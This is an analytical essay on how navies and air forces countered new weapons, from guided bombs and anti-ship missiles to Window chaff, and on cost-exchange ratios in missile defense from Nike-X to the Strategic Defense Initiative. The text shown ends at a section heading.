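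Five months passed between the first attacks and a working jammer at Anzio, but jamming was only one reason the bombs became less dangerous. The military historian Chris McNab notes that the bomber had to fly slowly and level while its crew steered the bomb, which made it an easy target for Allied fighters. The Naval Gazing blog article *German Guided Bombs Part 4* counts 13 ships that the bombs definitely sank and five more that they may have sunk, and says aircraft losses forced the Germans to give up the campaign.

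### Why the lesson faded

After 1944, ships faced no guided missiles in combat for 23 years. The missiles that navies built in that time made the Anzio jammers useless, because those jammers interfered with the link between the bomber and the bomb, and a radar-homing missile needs no such link. It flies toward the target's expected position, switches on a small radar in its nose for the last few miles, and steers toward the echo.

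The US Navy also relied on aircraft carriers. CIMSEC's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* says the dominance of carrier aviation left anti-ship missiles without a sponsor there until 1967. The article is about offensive weapons, but the same outlook probably held back defenses. Officers who expected their aircraft to sink enemy ships at long range had less reason to pay for equipment that would matter only in the last minute of a missile's flight.

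### Deceiving a missile or destroying it

A crew can deceive a radar-homing missile, which naval officers call soft kill, or destroy it, which they call hard kill. The main soft-kill device is chaff, thin metal-coated strips that the ship fires into the air to form a cloud. Strips about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflect its signal strongly, so the cloud can look like a ship on the missile's radar, and the real ship sails away while the missile flies toward the cloud. A ship can also jam the missile's radar with noise or false echoes. Chaff and jamming both require rough knowledge of how the radar works, but chaff is cheap and a ship can launch it in seconds.

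Hard kill means hitting the missile with another missile or with gunfire, and there is little time to do it. A ship's radar 20 meters above the water can first detect a missile flying 3 meters above the water when it is about 25 kilometers away. The French Exocet flies at 0.93 times the speed of sound and covers that distance in about 80 seconds. A small gun that is effective to 1.5 kilometers has less than five seconds to hit it.

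Gunners had solved part of this problem in 1944, when they used radar and a gun-aiming computer to shoot down V-1s on the English coast. But the V-1 flew a steady course thousands of feet up, while a sea-skimming missile comes straight at the ship, just above waves that also reflect radar. The Americans developed Phalanx, a six-barreled gun whose radar follows both the missile and the gun's own shells, so that a computer can correct the aim during firing. Its early version fired 3,000 rounds a minute, or just under 250 in the time available. No crew could react that fast, so the gun had to find the target, decide and fire by itself, which required a fast digital computer small enough to fit on the mount. The US Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1973 and put the first production guns on a carrier in 1980, thirteen years after a missile first sank a warship. The Soviet navy had a comparable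 gun, the AK-630, a few years earlier.

### From *Eilat* to Latakia

That first warship was the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats near Port Said fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles at it. Three hit, killing 47 of the crew. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte 1994), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, reports that the ship had 4.5-inch and 40-millimeter guns but did not use them because the attack came as a surprise. Israeli intelligence had known about the missiles at Port Said but had not told the captain.

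By 1973 the Israeli navy relied on small, fast boats with chaff and jammers. On 6 October five of them met Syrian missile boats off the port of Latakia. The Syrians' Styx missiles could reach about 25 nautical miles and the Israelis' Gabriel missiles only 12, so at 35 knots the Israelis had to spend about 22 minutes within Styx range before they could fire back. The Syrians launched eight missiles, and chaff drew all of them away. The Israelis then closed in and hit with six of their 11 Gabriels.

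In later battles the Israelis added jamming and sharp turns at high speed. Schulte counts 47 Styx missiles fired at Israeli vessels during the war, none of which hit, although some reports put the number fired as high as 55. Of the 50 Gabriels the Israelis fired, 19 hit. Israeli crews also shot down or hit three missiles with machine guns, but many officers thought the decoys would have drawn those missiles away anyway.

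Israel took at most six years to answer the missile, from the sinking of *Eilat* to the Battle of Latakia. It may have taken less, because its boats probably had a workable defense before Latakia. Nobody fired enough missiles at Israeli ships in between to show when the risk fell.

### *Sheffield*

After 1973, every navy could have known that chaff worked against anti-ship missiles. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet at the British fleet, and one hit the destroyer HMS *Sheffield*. Twenty men died, and the ship sank six days later.

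Schulte wrote that *Sheffield* did not act because it had too little warning. The British Board of Inquiry, whose report was still secret when he wrote, gave a different explanation, which the defense analyst Richard Beedall summarizes. The destroyer HMS *Glasgow* detected the approaching aircraft, but the officer in charge of *Sheffield*'s operations room did not react. The anti-air warfare officer was having coffee, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. Nobody called the captain or fired chaff, and some weapons were unloaded and unmanned. Officers on the bridge saw the missile coming but did not warn the crew. The Board thought quick and correct reactions might have defeated the attack.

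The fleet also lacked defenses that existed elsewhere. Beedall notes that it had no airborne radar and no Phalanx. A peer told Parliament in 1983 that weak protection against air-launched missiles had been the navy's major weakness for "10 years and more" (Hansard). The archive summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Countermeasures to Exocet*, a naval staff minute on the attack, lists chaff, helicopter jamming and the need for early warning, and describes hard-kill weapons as ineffective.

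Three weeks later, on 25 May, the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* detected two Exocets and diverted both with chaff. The missiles flew on through the cloud, locked on to the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and hit it, killing 12 people. Soft-kill defences such as chaff divert missiles without destroying them, which can endanger nearby ships that have no decoys of their own.

### *Stark*

An Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocets in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, killing 37 of the crew. The crew fired none of the ship's defensive weapons. The Navy's investigation, much of which has been released (U.S. Navy, 2018), lists Standard missiles, a 76-millimeter gun, Phalanx, chaff and machine guns among those available.

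The ship's radar picked up the jet at 8:58 p.m., eleven minutes before the first Exocet hit. At 9:03 a radar operator asked to send a standard warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. At 9:05 the jet turned toward the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody noticed. It fired its first missile at about 9:07. A sailor was sent to arm the chaff launchers at 9:08. The Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout.

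Iraqi jets flew past American ships every day, so the officers expected this one to pass too. *Stark*'s captain, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because on automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. That was a reasonable fear. Less than fourteen months later, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

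Other failures are harder to excuse. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the operator of the missile-warning receiver had turned off its alarm because it sounded too often. The Navy's investigators found that Phalanx had a wrongly connected wire, had intermittently failed a test, and was overdue for a calibration firing. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi jet had made a similar approach to the destroyer USS *Coontz*. When it came within 39 miles, the destroyer's crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff.

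*Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the Navy's conclusion that *Stark*'s systems could have defended the ship "if properly employed". That may be too confident. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, one of *Stark*'s sister ships sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets in trials three days before the attack, and the missiles fired at *Stark* may have come in along the edge of Phalanx's blind zone. Turning the ship would have solved the blind-zone problem, but *Stark* never changed course. Chaff had a better chance of working, because a full cloud forms in seconds.

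| | Relevant defenses that existed | Aboard | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eilat*, 1967 | Chaff and jamming, known since the Second World War | Guns | None |
| Israeli boats, 1973 | Chaff and jamming | Chaff, jammers, guns | All of them |
| *Sheffield*, 1982 | Chaff, jamming, Phalanx, airborne radar | Chaff, guns, Sea Dart missiles | None |
| *Stark*, 1987 | Chaff, jamming, Phalanx | Chaff, Phalanx, guns, Standard missiles | None |

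### Schulte's count

Schulte collected 25 incidents from 1967 to 1992 and sorted the targets by whether their crews could defend them and whether they tried. Defenseless targets, mostly merchant ships, had no means of stopping a missile. "Defendable" targets had the means, but their crews did not use them because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment. Crews of defended targets tried to deceive or destroy the missile.

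| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenseless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% |

The half hit is a near miss that sank a fishing boat. Using a defense seems to have cut the risk by more than half. Schulte found that whenever an alert crew used decoys or jamming, the whole salvo missed. He found only one confirmed hard kill, in February 1991, when a missile from HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm fired at the battleship USS *Missouri*.

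A few episodes largely determine these rates. Reports from the Iran-Iraq war account for 53 of the 63 shots at defenseless ships and 52 of the hits. The 47 Styx missiles that missed the Israelis make up more than a third of the shots at defended targets, and without them the hit rate against those targets rises from 26% to 43%. Schulte also counts the two missiles that hit *Atlantic Conveyor* twice, as misses against *Ambuscade* and as hits on a ship that did not defend itself, although his text says *Atlantic Conveyor*'s crew fired at them with small arms. Counting them once, as hits on a defended group of ships, raises the hit rate against defended targets from 26% to 28%.

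Schulte's warning that the trend favored the missile rests on even less evidence. From *Sheffield* onward, he gives a 45% hit rate against defended targets (nine hits from 20 missiles). Eight of those hits were American missiles striking Libyan and Iranian vessels, and he only assumed that the Libyans had tried to defend themselves. British and American ships that used their defenses faced seven missiles, one of which hit HMS *Glamorgan*, and seven is too few to establish a trend in either direction.

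The sample also can't show how much of the difference was due to the defenses. Crews that used chaff had seen the missile coming, and they may have differed in training and equipment from those caught by surprise. The Center for Maritime Strategy adds that most of the weapons were designed from the 1950s to the 1970s and that none of the wars was between equal navies. Even so, the Navy League thinks the thesis had an outsized role in the work of Wayne Hughes, Schulte's adviser and an influential writer on naval tactics.

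### *Moskva* and the Red Sea

On 14 April 2022 the Russian cruiser *Moskva*, flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, sank south of Odesa. Ukraine said two of its Neptune missiles had hit the ship the day before, and American officials agreed. Russia blamed a fire that set off ammunition. *Moskva* carried long-range and short-range anti-aircraft missiles and six AK-630 guns. Russia has published no inquiry like those into *Sheffield* and *Stark*, so it is unclear whether the crew saw the missiles or whether the weapons were working and switched on. In Schulte's terms, *Moskva* could have been either defendable or defended.

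Hard kill has a much better record in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in November 2023 with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. American and allied warships shot down many of them, usually with missiles that cost far more than the drones they destroyed. On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. No Houthi missile is known to have hit an American warship before the two sides agreed a truce in May 2025. Missiles did hit merchant ships, fatally damaging the cargo ship *Rubymar* in February 2024 and killing three sailors on the *True Confidence* in March.

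The contrast fits Schulte's classes, but nobody outside the navies can calculate a comparable hit rate, because there is no public count of how many missiles the Houthis aimed at warships or how many would have missed anyway. The American crews also had months of practice and expected to be attacked, unlike the crews of *Sheffield* and *Stark*. Being ready to fire also put friendly aircraft at risk. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down an American fighter flying near its carrier, though both crew members survived.

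## Why attackers often waste the surprise of a new weapon

Attackers sometimes hold back a new weapon that works, but more often they use it before they have enough of it, or enough troops behind it, to gain much. Both mistakes waste part of the vulnerability window, when the weapon can do the most.

### When to use a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described the choice a government faces when it has something that works best while the enemy is unaware of it, such as a broken code, a double agent or a new weapon. Using it may reveal it, but if the government saves it for a more important day, the enemy may discover it in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to cyberattacks in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014).

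The owner knows what is at stake this year and how often higher stakes come up, but not when they will come up next. The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The model needs these quantities:

- *s*, the stakes this year, meaning what the owner would gain by using the resource now
- *T*, the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the owner uses it
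- Pr(*s* ≥ *T*), the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year
- *G*(*T*), the average gain in the years when they do
- *P*, persistence, the chance that a resource left unused this year will still work next year
- *S*, stealth, the chance that a resource used this year will still work next year
- *w*, the discount rate, which is 0.9 if a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today
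- *V*, the value of owning the resource

In a year of high stakes the owner collects the gain and keeps the resource with probability *S*. In any other year the owner gains nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. So

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)[*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)]*wPV*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die that sets the stakes each year. When *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, an owner with a threshold of 3 acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time. This gives *V* = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77, the highest value for any threshold. The last column below applies the same formula to a die marked 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which they use to represent international affairs, where the largest events matter far more than ordinary ones.

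| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Value, faces 1 to 6 | Value, faces 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First face (always acts) | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| Second | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| Third | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| Fourth | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| Fifth | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| Sixth | 2.94 | 15.7 |

Using the resource now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the owner should use it when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. With the ordinary die, that threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the owner should use it on a roll of three or more but not on a two. Waiting is better when the secret would probably last if unused but not if used, and when rare occasions are worth far more than common ones.

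With the ordinary die, an owner who acts on every roll gets 95% of the best value, while one who holds out for a six gets about half. Waiting too long was also a worse mistake than acting too soon in the die game in Axelrod's 1979 article. On average, waiting for a three or more earned $8.25, acting at once earned $7, and holding out for a six lost $3.

### Chaff over Germany

Chaff, the metal strips that drew missiles away from Israeli boats in 1973, is a good test of the model because two air forces had it and held it back. In the Second World War it was mainly a device for attackers. Bomber crews dropped it to fill the enemy's radar screens with false echoes, which countered the radar-guided guns and night fighters that defenders used against bombers.

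In April 1942 the British chiefs of staff approved the use of Window, strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft to confuse enemy radar. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would also blind the radar sets in night fighters, and the chiefs withdrew permission because the Germans might drop it over Britain. The Germans had a similar device called Düppel. According to Northlincsweb's *The Introduction of Window*, they had not used it either, because they too feared that the enemy would copy it.

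The formula has no separate term for imitation, but the loss from it can be subtracted from the gain. If each use in the ordinary die game also gives the enemy something worth 2 points, the best threshold rises from three to four. Britain had less to lose from imitation as the German bomber force shrank. By the spring of 1943 the Air Ministry thought Germany could send at most 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England, while Bomber Command would soon send almost 800 to one city.

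Window was also becoming less of a secret. By 1942 it was common gossip in the air force, and a newspaper had printed a cartoon inspired by it. In October an intelligence report said the Germans certainly understood the principle, and Henry Tizard, the government's prewar adviser on air defense, concluded that Britain should use it at once. A conference in November, which Tizard did not attend, postponed its use again. Sholto Douglas of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters.

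In March 1943 the air staff estimated that Window would save 35% of the bombers the enemy was shooting down, or 17 for every thousand sorties. That was optimistic because it assumed Window would make German radar useless. Bomber Command finally dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, after holding it back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*.

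Most of the figures below come from *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of the Royal Air Force's history. The percentages after the first row are calculated.

| Raids | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raids, 1942 | | | 4.1% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943 | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Essen, 25–26 July | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| Hamburg, three more raids to 3 August | 2,304 | 75 | 3.3% |
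| Berlin, three raids, 23 August to 4 September | 1,669 | 125 | 7.5% |

On the first night, searchlights wandered and a German controller was overheard saying he could not follow any aircraft. The History Learning Site gives an expected loss rate of 6% for raids on Hamburg. At that rate, Window may have saved 35 bombers that night, or about 20 if the 1942 average is a better guide. The second Hamburg raid caused a firestorm, and the attacks killed tens of thousands of people.

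Bomber losses began to rise within days. The attackers lost 1.6% of the bombers that reached Hamburg on the first raid and about 3%, or 45 bombers, on the second and third raids together. They lost 30 on the last raid, though thunderstorms contributed to those losses.

The Germans had relied on ground controllers who used radar to steer each night fighter to a bomber. They now let fighters go to the city under attack and find bombers by eye, a method they called Wild Boar. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of a Canadian official history, quotes a radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin after seeing them against the light of the raid: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." Other German aircraft dropped white flares from above to light up the bombers. On 31 August Bomber Command lost 7.6% of the aircraft it sent to Berlin. It lost 6.3% three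 nights later, and then stopped attacking the city until the autumn.

Window's clear advantage therefore lasted about a month, although the British had delayed using it for fifteen months. Berlin was farther away than Hamburg and harder to bomb, so comparing the two exaggerates how far the German defences had recovered. Window also kept some effect, since bombers that strayed from its cover suffered the most. The wait did let Bomber Command use Window with a larger force and with H2S, a new radar that showed crews the ground, but the officers who opposed using it earlier were mainly worried that German bombers would use it against Britain.

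### Gas, tanks and mines

The Germans had too few troops at Ypres in April 1915 to exploit their first big gas attack, because Erich von Falkenhayn, who headed the general staff, had refused to provide an extra division. He wanted only to test the weapon and to distract attention from troops he was moving to the Russian front. The attackers also had to wait all day for a suitable wind, which left them only a couple of hours of daylight. They stopped at limited objectives and dug in, and within days the Allies had their first crude masks.

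The British first used tanks on 15 September 1916, two and a half months into the Battle of the Somme. Of the 49 available, fewer than 40 reached their starting positions. Some helped the infantry capture the village of Flers, while others broke down or got stuck in shell holes. Months earlier, Ernest Swinton, an army officer who had promoted the tank from the start, had advised against using tanks a few at a time.

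Germany began laying magnetic mines in the autumn of 1939. A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the mine fired when this change moved a needle inside it. Ordinary sweepers, which cut the cables of moored mines, could not clear it because it lay on the seabed. On the night of 22 November, German aircraft dropped some by parachute in the Thames estuary. One landed on a mudflat at Shoeburyness, where the falling tide exposed it, and a naval team led by John Ouvry took it apart the next day.

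Once British engineers knew what the needle responded to, they fitted ships with electric cables that canceled the hull's magnetism and built sweeping gear that set mines off with pulses of current. Both were in wide use by the spring of 1940, when Germany was still building up its stock of mines. Dropping the mines from aircraft near the shore had made it far more likely that the British would recover one, which in the model's terms lowered the weapon's stealth. Its persistence was not high either, since the British had laid magnetic mines of their own in 1918.

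### Doubt, pressure and the need for a trial

Commanders who doubt a weapon give it little support, and the poor results then seem to confirm their doubts. Falkenhayn expected too little of gas to commit a reserve to it. The 1964 study by Trevor Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization compares this problem to a scientific revolution as the historian Thomas Kuhn described it. People who propose a new way of fighting have no record of success, and senior officers judge it by the methods they already know. From 1914 to 1916, British military thinking offered no workable way through trenches, barbed wire and machine guns, and the tank came from junior officers and outsiders.

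Pressure for results, by contrast, pushes commanders toward early use. Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander on the Somme, had already lost hundreds of thousands of men and wanted a success before the autumn rains. The rule from the die game allows for this, because high stakes are a good reason to use a resource immediately. But high stakes justify this only if the weapon can affect the outcome, and a few dozen unreliable tanks could not do much for an offensive by a dozen divisions.

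A commander may also have no way to find out whether the weapon works except to use it in battle. The same study considered peacetime maneuvers and firing ranges weak tests compared with war, because they lack fear, risk and an enemy who fights back. It expressed hope for a substitute that would let people control real weapons remotely, so that tanks could fight anti-tank guns without endangering anyone. Another institute reportedly might have a prototype within two years. An army that could test a weapon this realistically in private would not have to give away the surprise in a first battle to learn whether it works.

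The enemy also learns from the trial, and may learn faster. Theodore Ropp, a historian who contributed to the study, observed that small units found ways to cope with machine guns and rapid-firing artillery far sooner than armies learned how to attack with them. He explained that a well-trained unit under attack will use everything it has before it retreats, while a unit ordered to attack tends to wait until it has everything it needs.

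### Dupuy's eighteen weapons

Dupuy's group had about five months for the work. It commissioned 58 papers and identified 18 major advances in the killing power of weapons, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. For each, it dated the first workable prototype, adoption by an army, and assimilation. It considered a weapon assimilated only when troops used it confidently, could attack effectively with it, could deal with the enemy's counters, and suffered lower losses.

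The 15 to 20 years that the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found between invention and adoption come chiefly from the nineteenth century. After major wars, armies had small budgets and large stocks of old weapons, and officers who had built their careers on those weapons stayed in command. A French officer commissioned at 21 in 1872 would have been 63 when he first faced a European enemy, in 1914. Assimilation took about 20 more years after the first experimental adoption. The organization found that this interval had hardly changed in a century, although inventions were coming faster.

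The tank fits the second interval. Britain used it in 1916, and Germany had fully assimilated it by 1939 or 1940, when its armored divisions combined tanks with infantry, radio and aircraft. The tank does not fit the first interval, because wartime urgency took the British from a prototype to battle within a year. The Austro-Hungarian army had turned down a tank design in 1911, when there was no urgent need for one.

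Dupuy's group chose its 18 advances by judgment and called its results less than definitive. The list includes no warships, mines, poison gas or electronic devices. It also omits weapons that never became important, which might have had shorter or longer lags. The group acknowledged that it is hard to tell exactly when an army has finished assimilating a weapon. The 20-year figure is therefore a rough guide for land weapons and of little use for chaff, which any bomber crew could throw out of an aircraft.

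When a weapon does need new tactics, how slowly an army learns them may matter more than when it first uses the weapon. If learning takes years and the enemy can find even a partial counter within months, the army will waste most of its surprise whenever it starts. *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, a Dupuy Institute article by the historian Shawn Woodford, reports that Dupuy found only six tactical systems in history that fully matched their weapons, from Alexander's to the German armored attacks of 1940. Woodford thinks the German system gave Germany an advantage for perhaps two years.

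### Whether "waste" is only hindsight

Haig's early use of tanks is easier to call wasteful in hindsight. He did not know that the war would last until 1918, and waiting for hundreds of tanks meant attacking without any in the meantime. Tank crews learned on the Somme that their machines broke down easily and needed firmer ground and closer cooperation with infantry. No commander could have learned all of that in training, so the army had to give up some of the surprise to learn how to use tanks.

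The enemy may also learn little from a small first use. German commanders were not greatly impressed by the tanks of 1916, and Germany was slow to respond. It did issue an anti-tank rifle in 1918, so Ropp goes too far in saying that it failed to develop anti-tank weapons in the last part of the war because officials feared the effect on morale. The British still achieved surprise at Cambrai in November 1917 by massing more than 400 tanks and attacking without a long preliminary bombardment. They advanced up to about five miles but lacked the reserves to go on, and a German counterattack recovered much of the ground.

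Stealth is hard to estimate even afterward. Axelrod and Iliev's example of premature use is China's halt of rare earth shipments in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days, and importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China could no longer coerce anyone this way, though they warned that second-guessing a nation's choice is always problematic. In 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, and carmakers in other countries soon ran short of them.

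It is fairer to judge these decisions by what the people making them could have known at the time. Falkenhayn knew before the attack at Ypres that he had given it no reserves. The Germans who dropped mines beside a tidal shore could have foreseen that one might land on it, and Tizard had argued against holding Window back nine months before Hamburg. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, later wrote that in 1942 he had been certain the time had come to use Window, but his deputy did not press for its use at the conference that November.

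## The cost-exchange ratio and whether a defense can be kept up

A defender with a working counter has to pay for it as long as the attacks continue. The cost-exchange ratio helps show whether the defender can afford to. It is the defender's cost of stopping one more attacking unit divided by that unit's cost to the attacker. At a ratio of 5, an attacker who adds a million dollars' worth of weapons forces the defender to spend five million more or accept more damage.

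The ratio includes only the cost of stopping one more unit. It leaves out the cost of setting up the defense, such as the price of a radar, which is the same whether ten drones come or a hundred. Spreading that setup cost over every shot gives an average cost that can be several times higher.

### What a kill costs

Suppose each shot costs *c* and has a probability *p* of destroying its target, and a crew fires one shot at a time until it succeeds. The crew always fires a first shot, and with probability 1 − *p* it is then back where it started. The expected number of shots *N* is therefore 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. The expected cost of a kill is *c*/*p*, and if the attacker paid *a* for the weapon,

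cost-exchange ratio = *c* / (*p* × *a*).

The first two rows below use round prices, and the other two use prices from *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, a 2026 Just Security article. The drone is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. The Sting is a Ukrainian drone built to destroy it.

| Defender's weapon | Price of a shot | Assumed chance of a kill | Expected cost per kill | Price of the attacking drone | Ratio |
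|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large missile | $4 million | 0.9 | $4.4 million | $35,000 | 127 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 0.5 | $6,000 | $35,000 | 0.17 |
| Patriot missile, 2026 | $3 million | 0.9 | $3.3 million | $50,000 | 67 |
| Sting, 2026 | $2,500 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $50,000 | 0.10 |

The kill chances are assumptions, and the Patriot's record in 1991 is a reason to distrust official figures. But the contrast between the Sting and the Patriot does not depend on them. At 2026 prices, a Sting kill costs the defender less than the Shahed costs the attacker unless the Sting misses more than 19 times in 20. The Patriot's cost-exchange ratio would be 60 even if it never missed.

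Crews often have no time to see whether one missile hits before firing another. If they fire two $4 million missiles at once, the chance of a kill rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the cost per kill rises to $8.1 million. The second missile adds only 0.09 to the chance, so each extra kill it provides costs about $44 million. If half of the objects in a raid are decoys that the defender cannot recognize, the cost of stopping each real weapon doubles.

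### The American studies of 1964

The Pentagon calculated these costs in detail when it considered how to protect American cities from Soviet nuclear missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), finished that January, compared fallout shelters, bomber defenses, attacks on Soviet missiles before launch, and interceptors from Nike-X, a system then in development. Each defended city needed a $400 million radar installation, and each interceptor cost $1.25 million and had a 0.8 chance of destroying an object. Each additional kill therefore cost about $1.6 million. Defending 30 targets took $12 billion for radars and $4.9 billion for about 3,900 interceptors, so the average cost per kill was $5.4 million.

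To keep 60% of American industry intact by defending cities alone, the United States had to spend about $140 million for each additional Soviet missile. The missile itself cost about $25 million, so the ratio was 5.6. Each kill cost the defense only $1.6 million, but a missile could carry ten other objects besides its warhead, and the attacker could choose where to send it. An interceptor protected only the area within about 10 nautical miles, so interceptors at one city could not defend the next.

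Destroying some Soviet missiles before launch lowered the ratio. The table gives the results for the best mix of all the measures, assuming the Soviet Union spent $15 billion and put each missile in its own silo.

| Industry surviving | Population surviving | American cost of offsetting one more Soviet dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | $1.00 |
| 50% | 62% | $1.80 |
| 60% | 69% | $2.00 |
| 70% | 75% | $3.00 |

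The ratio rises because planners buy the most effective protection first. Against 400 missiles, $5.8 billion of fallout shelters raised the surviving share of the population from 30% to 52%, while another $16.6 billion, mostly for blast shelters, raised it only to 60%.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, finished in September 1964, considered the reverse case, in which the Soviet Union built a system like Nike-X to stop American missiles. The Soviets would pay about $2 million for each object they shot down. An American missile could deliver five small warheads for every thousand pounds it carried. Delivering those five would cost the United States about $7 million and shooting them down would cost the Soviets $10 million, a ratio of about 1.4.

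The September study nevertheless concluded that the United States could limit damage to itself at reasonable cost. Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who spent most of a year on the problem, reports in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that the main finding was much gloomier: the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment at less expense by enlarging its attack.

The September figures can support either reading. If the two countries spent equal amounts, 70 to 75% of Americans would survive a Soviet retaliatory strike. That was far more than would survive without defenses, but more than 50 million of the 210 million Americans would still die. Saving more people meant accepting a worse ratio.

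### McNamara's case against a large missile defense

In December 1966 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, drafted a memorandum advising President Lyndon Johnson not to deploy Nike-X. His reasoning, in U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), has four steps:

1. The United States prevents a Soviet attack by being able to absorb one and still destroy, for example, 20 to 30% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.
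2. The Soviet Union has essentially the same need to be able to destroy the United States.
3. An American defense good enough to threaten that ability would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its missile force, which it could do.
4. The risk of war and the damage from one would then be about what they were before, and both countries would have spent the money.

The cost ratio supports only the claim that the Soviet Union could respond. The memorandum's figures agree with the 1964 studies on this. McNamara put the cost of Galosh, the interceptor the Soviet Union was installing around Moscow, at $15 million or more per missile, including radars. At the September study's prices, an American warhead cost about $1.4 million to deliver. Even if Galosh never missed, the Soviet Union would spend over ten times as much to stop each warhead as the United States spent to deliver it. The ratio would fall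 to about four if each launcher had two reloads and could use them.

The attacker also had more warheads than it needed. In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) counted more than 2,200 American weapons on alert and said that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defense would have had to stop more than 80% of the weapons on alert to prevent that much damage.

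McNamara had to judge whether Soviet leaders *would* respond. His best evidence was American behavior. Washington had already paid to speed up the new Poseidon missile and to put three warheads on the new Minuteman III, in case the Soviet Union built a full missile defense and put several warheads on each of its large missiles. But Soviet leaders had not always followed cost ratios. McNamara thought they had wasted most of the money they spent on defenses against American bombers, about 85% of which would have got through.

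A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), a group of Pentagon advisers, reached the opposite conclusion. It expected the new Soviet defenses to leave Washington unsure how much damage it could inflict, while Soviet leaders would remain sure of destroying undefended American cities. An American defense would make them unsure too. That argument doesn't require a ratio below 1, because a defense can make an attacker doubt the result even if he could overcome it by spending enough.

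McNamara did not treat money as the main issue in public either. In a September 1967 speech he put the cost of a heavy shield at about $40 billion, according to a press report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. He argued that the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to cancel it. He also announced a smaller system, intended mainly for a future Chinese force. China could not afford to add missiles as the Soviet Union could, so the United States could accept a cost-exchange ratio against China that it could not accept against the Soviet Union.

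### The Nitze criteria

President Ronald Reagan revived the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. In a Philadelphia speech on 20 February 1985, his arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, set out conditions for deploying such defenses. Arms Control Wonk (2010) lists three: the defenses had to be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin. Time listed only the last two in February 1985.

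An enemy would have reason to strike first at a defense that could not survive an attack. If a defense was not cost-effective at the margin, the enemy would have reason to build more missiles, because it could defeat each addition for less than the defender had spent on it. To be cost-effective at the margin, a defense has to keep the cost-exchange ratio below 1.

Soviet negotiators made much the same argument as McNamara. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam noted that they claimed the American program would force them to build up their missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes his remark that the administration had "various fancy theories" about how to combine new defenses with deep cuts in missiles.

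Whether a defense is cost-effective depends on how much it is meant to protect. The criterion does not specify this, so a government that applies it has to. In the 1964 figures, the same technology costs the defender as much as the attacker if 40% of industry is to survive, and far more if 70% is. The test also assumes a long competition in which the attacker can always buy more, but some wars end before the attacker can do so.

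### When a bad ratio is worth paying

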